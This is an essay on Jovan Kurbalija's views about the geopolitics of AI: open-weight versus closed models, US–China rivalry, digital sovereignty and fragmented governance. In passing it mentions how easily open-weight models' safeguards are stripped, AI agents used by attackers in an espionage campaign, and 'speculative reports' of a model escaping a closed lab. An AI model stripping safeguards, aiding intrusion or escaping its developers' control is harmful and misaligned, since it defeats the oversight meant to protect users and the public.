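# Jovan Kurbalija on the geopolitics of AI and digital sovereignty

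## Who Kurbalija is and how he reads the US–China rivalry over AI

Jovan Kurbalija is a former diplomat from Serbia who founded and directs DiploFoundation (Diplo), a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats in digital policy. He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a forum for digital policy debates that Diplo runs with support from the Swiss government. According to *Jovan Kurbalija*, a profile on Diplo's own policy observatory, Digital Watch, he entered the field in 1992, when he set up a unit for information technology and diplomacy at an academy for diplomats in Malta.

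Kurbalija has spent most of his career on internet governance, the rules and institutions that determine matters like who assigns domain names and how far a state may regulate what its citizens see online. He sat on the UN Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004–2005 and then advised the chairman of the UN's Internet Governance Forum until 2010. His textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, is available in 11 languages, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Jovan Kurbalija*. In 2018–2019 he and Amandeep Singh Gill of India led the secretariat of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel's members included the economist Jean Tirole and eBay's director of data science, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* page.

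Kurbalija brings ideas from the older field of internet governance to his writing on AI, and he is aware of doing so. In his annual forecast of 8 January 2026, available as a machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), he joked that people from that field are like the man with a hammer who sees nails everywhere.

Kurbalija's argument about the US and China depends on what it means for an AI system to be open. A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce language. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well, and those numbers are the finished product. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Open-weight models have published weights that anyone can download, run and adapt. Open-source AI in the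 strict sense also requires the code and training information to be open, so that an outsider could work out how the model was made.

Few well-known models pass that stricter test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek* page compares models and lists those from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, along with Meta's Llama 2, as having open weights but closed datasets. Only BLOOM, a research model, is listed as having open datasets as well. Kurbalija usually calls all of them "open source". This is common and mostly harmless, but it causes problems in a few places below.

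### How openness became a matter of state

Kurbalija made his case for open-source AI in a blog post, "The strategic imperative of open source AI", which Diplo summarized in Digital Watch's *The strategic shift toward open-source AI*. According to the summary, two events in 2025 turned openness from an ideological stance into a geostrategic necessity.

DeepSeek caused the first one in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Diplo's comparison puts DeepSeek's price at $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $60 for OpenAI's rival model. The release alarmed investors, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, lost $589 billion of market value on 27 January alone, according to Chatham House. Its paper *Will China’s DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?* (2025), which gives that figure,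 also raised the prospect of other countries building cheap "sovereign" systems.

The second event was the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promised a supportive environment for open models and cited the "geostrategic value" of American ones becoming world standards. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, which compares the plan with one China released the same month, notes that the American plan praises open models without discussing their risks, whereas the Biden administration had been equivocal about them. The plan also lets developers choose between open and closed release, and the strongest American models stayed closed. Its commitment to openness is weaker than Kurbalija's phrase about a turning point suggests, and a commentary from Carnegie Mellon University found few details on how the plan would be implemented.

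Europe came third in Kurbalija's January 2026 forecast. He pointed to the EU's digital sovereignty declaration, adopted in Berlin the previous November, and to a new push from Brussels for open-source software. He summarized Europe's message as wanting its own AI and getting it through open source. Digital Watch's *Looking ahead* (2026) reported the same week that the European Commission was preparing an open-source strategy to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. By August the strategy had become part of a wider Technological Sovereignty Package, which *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) treats as a strategic turning point.

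Kurbalija pays less attention to why China develops AI openly than to the effects of its doing so. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre on eastern affairs, argues that closing a technological gap takes enormous effort and money, and that open development spreads the costs and risks. Kurbalija spoke warmly of the results in an interview with the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, calling the turn of many national AI strategies towards open source a "historic development", according to Digital Watch's *Open-source tech shapes the future of global AI governance*. Chinese officials have since made the same case to poorer countries. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) reported that at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026 they presented open models as a tool for development, in implicit contrast to expensive and restrictive American ones.

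Kurbalija is right that all three powers now favour openness in their declared policies, but Chinese companies are far ahead of American ones in what they release openly.

### TCP/IP, Linux and the cost of a model

Kurbalija expects open AI models to win, and he relies mainly on history to argue this. TCP/IP, the set of protocols on which the internet runs, defeated a rival called OSI in the 1980s, and the free operating system Linux outpaced costly proprietary systems in the 1990s. He concludes that open systems tend to prevail and that AI will follow. He also argues that open models have practical advantages, because many contributors improve them quickly and share the costs, and young engineers like working on them.

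The first analogy is weaker than it looks, because nobody owned OSI (Open Systems Interconnection) the way OpenAI owns its models. The international standards bodies behind OSI published its specifications. TCP/IP won largely because working software for it already existed and cost little, while OSI's committees were still drafting. If that history has a lesson for AI, it is that a cheap product people can use now beats an official one promised for later. That lesson helps DeepSeek's case, but it is about price and availability, not openness.

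Linux is a closer comparison, since it was an open product that competed with proprietary ones and took over the world's servers, though Microsoft's Windows kept the desktop. But Linux and language models are developed differently. Thousands of programmers can each improve a few lines of Linux, and the pieces add up. A language model comes out of a training run that somebody has to pay for as a whole. Outsiders can adapt the finished model, but they can't build the next generation through small changes. The licences also differ. Anyone who distributes a modified Linux kernel must publish the changes, whereas DeepSeek chose the permissive MIT licence, which lets a company improve the model and keep the improvements secret.

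How much this matters depends on the cost of training. The $5.576 million figure usually cited as evidence that DeepSeek made training cheap covers only the final training of V3, the model underneath R1. It is based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been gathering Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. A ministry or a university could therefore not have done the same with five million dollars.

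Martens (2025), at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, makes a better argument that AI can be cheap. Developers can have a large "teacher" model write out its reasoning on many questions, then train a small "student" model on the answers. The student becomes capable at a fraction of the teacher's cost. This supports Kurbalija's view that small models can rival large ones, although the method still requires someone to build the large model first.

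So the analogies support the modest claim that cheap, adaptable models will spread widely, but they don't show that anyone will keep paying to give away the expensive ones. OODA Loop's *China’s love of open-source AI may shut down fast* raised that doubt about the Chinese companies.

### AI as a commodity

In the January 2026 forecast, Kurbalija went further and said that AI was becoming a commodity, something one can more or less pick up in a shop. Economists call a good a commodity when its suppliers are interchangeable, so buyers choose on price. If language models are like that, owning one gives little power, and the race between American and Chinese laboratories to build the best one matters less.

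His example was Apple. He said the company had slowed its efforts to build a language model, and he paraphrased its thinking in his own words as "it is commodity, we have thousands of large language models". What he said about Apple's business held up well. Columbus' *Apple sets the tone for 2026* reported that Apple had confirmed a multi-year agreement to use Google's Gemini models, buying technology it could have tried to build itself.

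It is harder to say whether this makes AI a commodity, because observers disagree about what the deal shows. The technology analyst Evans (2026) sides with Kurbalija. He wrote in June that Apple was two years late and not at the cutting edge, but that most people use AI lightly, the product seemed good enough, and "when the producer is a commodity, distribution wins". State of AI's *Why we were wrong about Apple*, an investor-linked review of its own failed prediction, reaches the opposite conclusion. State of AI had expected Apple's research on small, efficient models to drive the market for AI on personal devices, but Apple "chose to rent the intelligence" because the quality people wanted in an assistant still came from very large models.

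Evans describes what most users need, while State of AI describes what Apple bought. Apple could choose from thousands of models, many of them free, but it signed a long contract with one of the few companies at the frontier, which buyers of a true commodity don't do.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a think tank's submission on EU policy, cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It adds that the leading companies' advantage increasingly comes from what they provide around the model, such as deployment infrastructure and safety tools. Customers who use open weights have to build these themselves or piece them together from other suppliers.

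According to Digital Watch's figures, OpenAI charged about 27 times as much as DeepSeek for the same amount of output. In a true commodity market, that gap would close quickly because the more expensive supplier would lose its customers.

These figures support about half of his claim. Models about three months behind the frontier are close to a commodity, since anyone can download one or buy a serviceable one for very little. But only a few companies sell frontier models, so they can charge high prices. Being three months behind hardly matters to a foreign ministry that wants help with summaries and drafts, but it could matter a great deal to a government defending its networks against attackers who may have the best models.

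### The plateau and the agents

Kurbalija thought the frontier unimportant because progress there had nearly stopped. In the forecast, he said that language models were hitting a plateau (the transcript has "platform", probably a mishearing). He considered the huge investment in data centres unjustified because "you can add more NVIDIA cards, but you won't get better inference." Digital Watch's *Will the AI boom hold or collapse?*, which summarises an earlier analysis of his, gives the reasoning: returns on computing power were diminishing, and language models have logical limits that scaling cannot remove.

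Others shared Kurbalija's view. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) described a performance plateau in December 2025, and Martens had dated diminishing returns from larger training runs to mid-2024. But Martens also described how developers then let models reason for longer before replying, which uses more computing power per answer and produces better answers. Kurbalija said this would not work, although it was already public knowledge ten months before he spoke.

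Apple's choice is also evidence against the forecast. If extra computing power had stopped producing better answers, small models would soon have caught up with large ones, and Apple could have relied on its own models. State of AI had made a similar bet on small models and later conceded that it had underestimated how much frontier scale would matter.

His wider view of the AI bubble doesn't depend on the plateau. He expected no crash on the scale of 2008, because too much pension money and too much of the world economy now depend on companies like Nvidia. Instead, he expected many small bursts, with a few giants absorbing the failed start-ups. This is in tension with his commodity claim, since a few giants are not supposed to end up controlling a commodity market, and he did not reconcile the two.

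His other forecast was that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, "won't be the critical development" of 2026. He listed cheap commodity AI, open source and bottom-up AI (small systems that institutions build and run themselves) as the things to watch. He argued that agents are useful only once organisations rearrange their work around them, and that organisations change slowly. He saw a sign of this difficulty in AI companies setting up consultancies to find out why customers made so little use of what they already had.

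Organisations differ widely in how fast they adopt AI. The Centre for Future Generations puts adoption in Europe at 55% among enterprises but only 17% among small and medium-sized firms. Those figures cover every kind of AI, so they are weak evidence about the use of agents. A technology can also be critical even when most organisations barely use it.

Attackers don't have to wait for office routines to change. The Centre points to a large espionage campaign, uncovered by Anthropic, in which attackers used AI agents to infiltrate major targets around the world. Kurbalija came closer to this danger elsewhere in the same forecast, when he warned that the millions of connections people use to link AI tools and build agents were potential back doors for attackers. He estimated that Diplo alone had close to 500 of these connections. Diplo's written version of the forecast kept that warning but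 left out both the plateau and the agents.

### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute over openness intensified in the United States in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Meta, IBM, Perplexity and others published an open letter urging the US to embrace open-weight models or risk falling behind. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July.

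Diplo responded with *The great AI schism between closed and open weight models*. The commentary credits only the organisation, so its arguments are Diplo's, although its vocabulary resembles Kurbalija's. It opens with the claim that a free Chinese model, K3, outperforms America's most closely guarded systems. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, a piece for the legal and security site Lawfare, more cautiously placed K3 within one generation of the most advanced American models.

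The signatories' economic case resembles Kurbalija's. They argue that open weights make it cheaper for start-ups and universities to enter the field, let many firms build competing products on one model, and free users from dependence on a single supplier. Diplo notes that most of the signatories earn their money from something other than selling access to models. Some sell the chips or cloud services that models run on, and they benefit when models are free. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Diplo puts in the closed camp, depend on selling access.

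The camps are less distinct than Diplo suggests. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model. Google sells the closed Gemini and gives away the open-weight Gemma, which may be enough to explain the silence Diplo found puzzling.

The signatories made a bolder claim about safety, that open models are safer because a worldwide community can inspect and repair public weights faster than any company's own team. This is the traditional argument for open-source software, but it applies poorly to AI models, as the Centre for Future Generations explains. Once a developer has released weights, it cannot recall the copies or ensure that they get safety fixes. Removing a model's safeguards takes little skill or money, and thousands of versions without them already circulate on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Centre grants that defenders benefit from running capable models on their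 own machines, but attackers benefit in the same way. Diplo attributed American caution partly to "speculative reports" of a model escaping from a closed lab.

Diplo argues that open weights offer a transparent framework for handling the knowledge that goes into AI systems. The loose use of "open source" weakens this argument. Published weights let a user run a model and test its behaviour, but they don't disclose whose writing went into the training, and Diplo's own table on DeepSeek marks the datasets as closed. Only open-source AI in the strict sense would provide the transparency Diplo wants, and the letter's signatories were not asking for that.

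### Trading one dependence for another

Kurbalija presents open models as a way to reduce reliance on the two great powers. Critics respond that most of the leading open models are Chinese, so adopting them would renew that reliance. The Centre for Future Generations argues that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Sharma compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications: the supplier gives away the weights, sells the services and equipment around them, and users come to depend on it.

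There is a good reply to this, at least for the model file itself. The software executive Matt Asay wrote that DeepSeek "stopped being Chinese the minute it was released on Hugging Face", in a column that Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement...'* reported. A ministry that runs the model on its own servers sends no data to China, and Beijing can't switch it off. Released weights can't be recalled, which is a serious problem for safety but protects the user here. The ministry is therefore more independent than it would be if it rented access to an American model over the internet.

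The gain also shrinks with time. At the pace of 2026, a downloaded model is well behind within a year, and its owner then depends on the Chinese company still giving models away. The model also keeps some of the behavior it learned in training. Chinese developers must vet their models for political alignment, and Just Security notes that the models refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. Diplo's page on DeepSeek suggests that self-hosting solves this, but self-hosting only removes the filters on DeepSeek's own service. Behavior learned in training stays in the weights until someone trains it out, and a slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal.

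Most of the dependence, however, may come from the chips, data centres and engineers needed to run a model for a whole country, rather than from the model itself. By the Centre's figures, the US has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the EU has 5–6%. A state that lacks any of these resources will probably buy them from whoever offers a convenient package, and Huawei already markets DeepSeek in Africa.

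A country can also build its national model on a base that isn't Chinese. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma, according to an official's account published by the Tony Blair Institute, while Singapore chose Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kurbalija said in the forecast that Mistral had developed its latest model with DeepSeek's methods, which suggests another option. Using another company's methods creates no obligation to that company, but only a company that can afford to train its own model can use them. The Centre recommends that European governments use their purchasing power to keep such companies in business, but warns that Mistral is 6–12 months behind the leaders.

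Kurbalija argues that the model matters less than the knowledge a society puts into it, so the model is only one of several layers a state needs to control.

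## What digital sovereignty requires and which states have it

Kurbalija defines digital sovereignty as a state's ability to control the infrastructure, services, data and AI knowledge on which it depends. He described these four layers in a blog post, which Diplo summarised in Digital Watch's *Global digital sovereignty shaped by infrastructure, services, data and knowledge*. Other writers use longer lists. *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also includes standards and protocols, such as those behind 5G and domain names. Kurbalija's version is easier to work with, but its infrastructure layer groups undersea cables with chip factories, although many states that run their own networks couldn't make advanced chips.

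### What a state can lose at each layer

The infrastructure layer covers cables, telecoms networks and the semiconductor supply chain. A state controls this layer if no outsider can cut its connections or stop it from replacing its equipment. China demonstrated in 2025 how a supplier can threaten that control. According to *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), in April and October China tightened export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and introduced licensing rules that applied even to foreign-made products containing traces of Chinese material. Kurbalija described a different weakness in his January 2026 forecast. ICANN, the organisation that manages the domain name system, is a Californian corporation, so an American legal order could in theory force it to remove a country's domain. He doesn't expect this, because it would hurt American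 interests too.

Services are the platforms people use every day, such as cloud computing, search engines and social media. The best-known European example of losing one is the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Creative Collaboration's *This rise of the splinternet?* (2026) recounts that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on it in February 2025. Microsoft described the step as a targeted measure against an account and said it had stayed in contact with the court throughout. It declined to explain in detail how the disconnection happened, according to SogetiLabs' *Access Denied* (2026). Washington could evidently cut off one official's email, but the case doesn't prove that it could do the same to a whole institution. Kurbalija's own example is a Serbian he knows of, whose business depended on a YouTube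 channel that YouTube removed. The company ignored the owner's complaints and the Serbian government couldn't help. Kurbalija thinks only the American and Chinese governments could have helped.

Control of data depends on where it is stored and whose law applies to it, and data stored in one country can be subject to another's law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. The authorities need a warrant or similar legal order, but the customer may never hear of it. The House of Lords Library quotes Civo, a British cloud company that competes with the American giants, as saying that providers have no legal duty to tell customers about such requests. Nigeria has tried to protect its data with a data protection statute, detailed regulations and a draft Digital Sovereignty Bill, yet Völkerrechtsblog's *The Regulatory-Command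 Asymmetry* (2026) concludes that political will and good drafting can't guarantee sovereignty over data. The US government also lobbies against such laws. ITWeb Brainstorm quotes a diplomatic cable, signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio and seen by Reuters, warning that they could "enable censorship".

The AI knowledge layer covers control over AI models and the ability to train and deploy them. On 13 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. García-Herrero and Dutta report that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide rather than build the access controls in that time. Foreign governments had no say in the restriction or the withdrawal.

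### The Netherlands, layer by layer

The Netherlands shows how much digital sovereignty a rich and well-connected country can achieve. It has about 18 million people and one industrial asset that no other state can match, ASML, which holds more than 95% of the market for the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. But these machines go to factories elsewhere. Taiwan's TSMC has about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking, and the Dutch buy finished chips like everyone else. They also don't have full control over ASML's exports, since American pressure helped persuade them to keep its best machines out of China.

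The country depends mainly on American companies for services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the global cloud market, and about three-quarters of Europe's listed companies rely on US technology providers, according to figures collected in The Quantum Record's *Digital Sovereignty Movement Grows as Global Infrastructure Concentrates Under Few Companies*. Khan lost access to his email even though the Netherlands hosts the International Criminal Court.

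Strict European privacy law protects Dutch data, and a ministry can require storage within the country. But if the storage provider is American, the US CLOUD Act also applies. All of Europe produced three notable AI models in 2024, compared with 40 from the US and 15 from China. Dutch institutions can download open-weight models and share European supercomputers, but those supercomputers run largely on American-designed chips.

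*Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that EU member states lack the scale to supply their own digital infrastructure and trade too much with their neighbours to isolate themselves. ASML gives the Dutch, and through them the EU, useful leverage, but a state can have strong leverage and still control none of the four layers.

### Only three countries?

Kurbalija argues that only the United States, China and North Korea have near-complete sovereignty across all four layers. The US got there through technological leadership. Americans developed many of the internet's basic technologies, Silicon Valley companies spread across the world, and the CLOUD Act extended the reach of American law along with them. Chander's *Sovereignty 2.0* calls the American version "digital sovereignty by default". China used industrial policy and regulation to build its own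 messaging, payment, search and cloud companies, and it requires much of the data they generate to stay under Chinese jurisdiction. North Korea relied on isolation, tightly controlling its internal network and letting very few people onto the global internet.

The American claim to digital sovereignty is weakest in chip manufacturing. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in factories that are mostly in Taiwan. GlobalFoundries, the largest contract chipmaker based in the US, has about 4% of the market. South Korean companies lead in the fast memory that AI chips need, and China refines about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. The US has leverage over many of these suppliers because they need American designs, software and customers, but that leverage would not help if a war or blockade closed the Taiwanese factories.

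China has the minerals and roughly two and a half times the generating capacity of the US, but it lacks advanced chips. Its main contract chipmaker, SMIC, has about 5% of the world market, Huawei's AI chips are about a generation behind, and the country has around 14% of the computing power in the large AI clusters that García-Herrero and Dutta count. Kurbalija's knowledge layer includes the ability to train models, so by his definition the chip shortage is a gap in China's sovereignty. The shortage has slowed Chinese developers, but they still release open-weight models.

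The claim that North Korea has digital sovereignty is the hardest to defend. According to Diplo's summary, its external connections run through neighbouring countries, so those neighbours could cut them. In 2016 a configuration error revealed only 28 websites under the country's own domain. There is little public evidence that North Korea can train or deploy advanced AI at scale, and it is not among the seven economies García-Herrero and Dutta assess.

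The list mixes two qualities, freedom from foreign interference and the capacity to do things. North Korea is fairly free from interference because it has little for foreigners to interfere with. It would drop off a list based on capacity, while the US and China look less secure than Kurbalija suggests if the criterion is independence. Chatham House considers self-sufficiency probably impossible even for "technology superpowers". His claim works best as a rough statement that two countries are far ahead of everyone else, which García-Herrero and Dutta also conclude.

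### Knowledge, data and "techno-slavery"

In the four-layer scheme, "knowledge" means AI models. In the forecast, Kurbalija used the word more broadly to mean the insights and judgement that people and institutions produce, for which data is "just ingredients". In this broader sense, a foreign ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own servers still keeps its knowledge, because its diplomats' thinking stays inside the ministry. Kurbalija considers that thinking the more valuable thing to protect, and he complained that public debate is still mostly about data protection.

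Kurbalija used the webinar he was speaking in as an example of how AI services capture knowledge. If someone had switched on an AI summariser, he said, it would be collecting the participants' reflections and perhaps some wisdom, not just a record of who attended. The same happens when a personal AI on a phone connects to a company's central system. Each question and correction gives the company information about how the user works.

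The contract determines whether the company can use any of this. Many business agreements forbid suppliers to train models on customers' material, and people who share an insight with a machine still have it. Vincent, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, offers a more careful version of Kurbalija's worry. When programmers ask a chatbot instead of posting on a public forum like Stack Overflow, their exchanges end up on private servers where others can't read them. Vincent calls this a "quasi-enclosure" because some users keep copies and the public still benefits if companies sell the resulting models cheaply. On this account, a society loses shared access to its knowledge before it loses the knowledge itself. Kurbalija also worries about the second kind of loss, which no contract would fix. He said that students who have ChatGPT write their essays are no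 longer developing critical thinking.

The term "techno-slavery" came up when the moderator asked Kurbalija about techno-feudalism, the idea that large platforms now resemble feudal lords collecting rent from everyone on their land. Kurbalija thought the risk could go further. Peasants had some agency, he said, whereas people who hand all their knowledge to big systems could lose the right to make choices, though he did not want to be alarmist. A month later the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who popularised the term techno-feudalism, used similar language in *Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026), which argues that only the political left can tame the big technology companies. Kurbalija's answer is less political. He thinks people and institutions should run their own AI and then decide for themselves how much of their lives to automate.

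"Slavery" is too strong a word for the present situation, because Kurbalija defines it as the absence of choice, and someone who dislikes one AI service can usually move to another. Moving gets harder as an organisation builds its notes, customised tools and working habits around one supplier. Kurbalija therefore wants interoperable standards that would let users take their work from OpenAI to Anthropic or DeepSeek, so that AI doesn't repeat the lock-in of social media.

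### Connections nobody counts

Diplo has close to 500 connections to outside AI tools through APIs, which let one program use another. These connections make Diplo dependent on those tools and are also a security risk. Kurbalija asked listeners to imagine someone cutting all such links at once, and predicted a "major collapse of the modern digital industry".

Organisations seldom decide to become this dependent. A team links a translation tool to its document system, another adds a transcription service, and after a few years nobody has a full list of the services in use. As SogetiLabs puts it, "dependency is no longer designed, but accumulated". Diplo builds its own AI and urges others to do the same, so its figure suggests that local AI alone doesn't remove this dependence. However, the figure was a rough count and doesn't show how many of the links Diplo could lose without much trouble.

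In January 2026, France proposed an index of digital resilience and an EU observatory to map member states' reliance on foreign technology, according to Digital Watch's *Weekly #247 From bytes to borders* (2026). Mügge, in *Making digital sovereignty tractable* (2026), thinks any attempt to measure digital sovereignty in general is "doomed to fail" and prefers to remove particular vulnerabilities one at a time. Both approaches would need an inventory of connections like the one Kurbalija made in his head.

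### Content rules and the Berlin declaration

Kurbalija also defends a state's power to make rules about online content in its own territory, which doesn't require chip factories. His example was Germany, which restricts Nazi material because of its history. He argued that some 80 million Germans live under a government they elected, and that foreign technology companies have no right to tell them their laws are backward. He criticizes other aspects of European technology regulation, but he thinks Europeans should set the rules and companies have to adapt.

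This argument relies heavily on elections, yet Kurbalija applies its conclusion to countries in general, including those without free elections. He acknowledged the danger of censorship but said it should not distract from the basic principle. His Diplo colleague Marília Maciel gives the danger more weight. In *Digital sovereignty*, an opinion piece written in a personal capacity, she warns that security-minded officials could take over the language of sovereignty and put national security ahead of individual rights.

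Content rules also cross borders. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the EU's highest court held that European law does not prevent national courts from ordering the removal of a post worldwide. Pressure also comes from the American side, where, as Maciel describes, Trump Media and the video platform Rumble sued a Brazilian Supreme Court judge in Florida over his orders to suspend accounts. Kurbalija's principle, applied consistently, counts against both the lawsuit and worldwide removal orders, because it lets Brazil, not Europe, decide what Brazilians see.

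Kurbalija was more optimistic about the Berlin declaration of 18 November 2025, which he said had "kicked off" a European sovereignty movement. But the movement is older, since Floridi was already writing about a fight for digital sovereignty in 2020, and the EU had spent years trying to set global rules through its privacy law.

Kurbalija's emphasis on open source as Europe's route to sovereignty also leaves out much of what Europe is doing. In December 2025 the EU launched a plan to secure raw materials, and Digital Watch's *The European marathon towards digital sovereignty* argues that the EU can't be sovereign unless it depends less on other countries for these materials. Later measures aim to expand chip production and triple data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to The Living Library. Kurbalija's four layers explain why the EU needs these measures as well, since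 open software does little for a country that can't get the hardware to run it.

### How much control is enough

Kurbalija concludes that most countries should seek enough control to protect critical systems and democratic stability while staying part of the global digital economy. Few specialists would now disagree. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call full sovereignty over AI infeasible for almost any country and recommend "managed interdependence" in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) prefers "managed dependency", a term that makes the imbalance of power more explicit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses "agency under constraint" to mean that a state can still switch providers, impose conditions and adapt technology to its needs.

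To put the idea into practice, Tanner and colleagues propose that a government map its dependencies layer by layer, choose which ones it can realistically reduce, diversify its suppliers, and use standards and procurement rules to make switching easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC are among Brookings' donors and would benefit from continued interdependence. The report says that donations did not influence its findings, and authors with no obvious stake have reached similar conclusions.

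García-Herrero and Dutta accept that only the US and China can come close to owning the whole chain of AI technology, but they doubt that good rules and many suppliers are enough for everyone else. They rate the EU a leader on five of seven tools of governance and weak on nine of eleven layers of production. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, European regulators had no legal means to stop it, because a regulator can forbid a company to sell something but can't easily make it keep selling. García-Herrero and Dutta propose "programmable sovereignty", which combines regulation with a small amount of computing power that several states own together. They compare it to a spare wheel. The states would keep buying foreign AI in normal times, but if a supplier cut them off, they could move their most important systems to the shared machines and negotiate from that position.

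Kurbalija's formula does not define "enough control", but a government can test for it by checking whether its hospitals and tax offices would keep working for six months without a given supplier. The answer will depend on how quickly the supplier can do harm. A company can close an email account or withdraw a model within hours, whereas a state cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones for years. This is a reason to start with services and models, even though states depend more deeply on chips.

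Brookings is more optimistic about Europe, finding EU members among the leaders in every layer except computing hardware. The difference arises largely because Brookings rates the EU by the best of its 27 members, even though a strength in Finland, for example, helps Portugal only if Finland agrees to share it.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* raises a different objection, that failing to use the best systems is one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. Kurbalija would answer that AI is a commodity and that states can manage with systems that are good enough. A spare wheel of shared machines fits his view better than the institute's, because those machines would probably run open-weight models that are weaker than the best ones.

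The shared machines also have to be built. The EU already pools supercomputers through a programme called EuroHPC, but in early 2026 its planned "gigafactories", which would be large enough for frontier AI, were still at the stage of a call for expressions of interest. García-Herrero and Dutta admit that a country with enough computing power of its own would be tempted to stop sharing it. They propose agreeing on binding rules before construction starts, but don't claim that this would be enough to hold a coalition together.

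## How rivalry divides AI governance and weakens international talks

States must agree on rules before they can share computing power, but Kurbalija expects little international agreement on digital matters. In his January 2026 forecast, he discussed the obstacles under geostrategy, which he divides into geopolitics, geoeconomics and geo-emotions. Geopolitics means competition among the big powers, mainly the US and China. Geoeconomics covers trade, taxation and technology companies' global business. Geo-emotions is his own term for public feeling about technology as a force in world politics, and he bet that it would matter most in 2026.

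### Two hubs, or three

Kurbalija said that digital fragmentation was accelerating, with the global digital space dividing into blocs that have different services, rules and suppliers. He expected the blocs to form around the United States and China, and left open whether Europe would become a third hub. The blocs still share the same underlying technical internet, including its system of addresses and domain names, so people in one bloc can email people in another.

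Kurbalija thinks it possible but unlikely that a US legal order would make ICANN remove a country from that system. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran, Syria and North Korea asked US courts to seize those countries' national domains. A federal appeals court refused in 2016, citing the harm to others who relied on the domains. In 2022 ICANN rejected a Ukrainian request to disconnect Russia's domains. Both decisions support his optimism, but neither shows what ICANN would do if the US government ordered a removal.

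*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the blocs became easier to see in the summer of 2026. The US State Department runs Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to secure their supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The group grew to 24 signatories in June. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai.

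Germany, Greece and the Netherlands were among the countries that joined Pax Silica in June, and the EU joined too. Europe has therefore tied itself to the American hub for hardware, while trying to rely less on American software. It still has its own rules, but it has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. For now, Europe is only partly a third hub, alongside the United States and China. Countries' ties to the hubs are also loose, since Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding and can't stop a signatory from running Chinese models.

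Kurbalija argues that technology companies earn money all over the world, so they lose when trade and tax rules diverge between countries. He also expected economic questions, such as access to rare minerals and language models, to become security questions. Pax Silica illustrates both points. Its planned pilot project with Panama's ports and customs authorities would certify where chips and minerals come from so that officials can clear them faster. If it works and spreads, approved goods will cross borders more quickly than others, and companies will have a reason to choose suppliers inside the group.

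### Geo-emotions and the American elections

Kurbalija based his forecast on an Ipsos survey. By his account, 38% of Americans were enthusiastic about AI, among the lowest shares anywhere, while about 80% of Chinese people were "happy to use" it. The comparison is rough because he hedged the Chinese figure with "I think" and because being happy to use AI isn't quite the same as being enthusiastic about it. Diplo's written version of the forecast, in Digital Watch's *Weekly #244 Looking ahead* (2026), repeated the idea without either number.

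Kurbalija's argument depends more on a divide within the United States than on China. The public is sceptical of AI, partly because of several years of doomsday scenarios, while the industry is enthusiastic and keeps investing. The Trump administration is close to the industry and benefits from the boom. He cited estimates that AI investment had produced 35–50% of American growth in 2025. He saw a first sign of conflict in the states, where Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and California were both resisting federal attempts to centralise AI regulation.

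He concluded that AI would be "probably not decisive, but important" in the November 2026 congressional elections, a forecast that almost any result would fit.

His argument is also about US domestic politics, although the term "geo-emotions" implies an effect on world politics. He links the two by pointing out that the AI industry is so concentrated in the US that events there are critical for the future of AI.

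### Who can the YouTuber complain to?

Kurbalija judges a governance process by whether it helps governments protect their citizens' digital interests, such as their data, knowledge and security. He derives this test from the social contract, under which people pay taxes and do military service in return for the state's protection. He argues that the state can't provide that protection online. A Serbian who lost a business when YouTube removed their channel had nobody to complain to, despite decades of conferences on internet governance.

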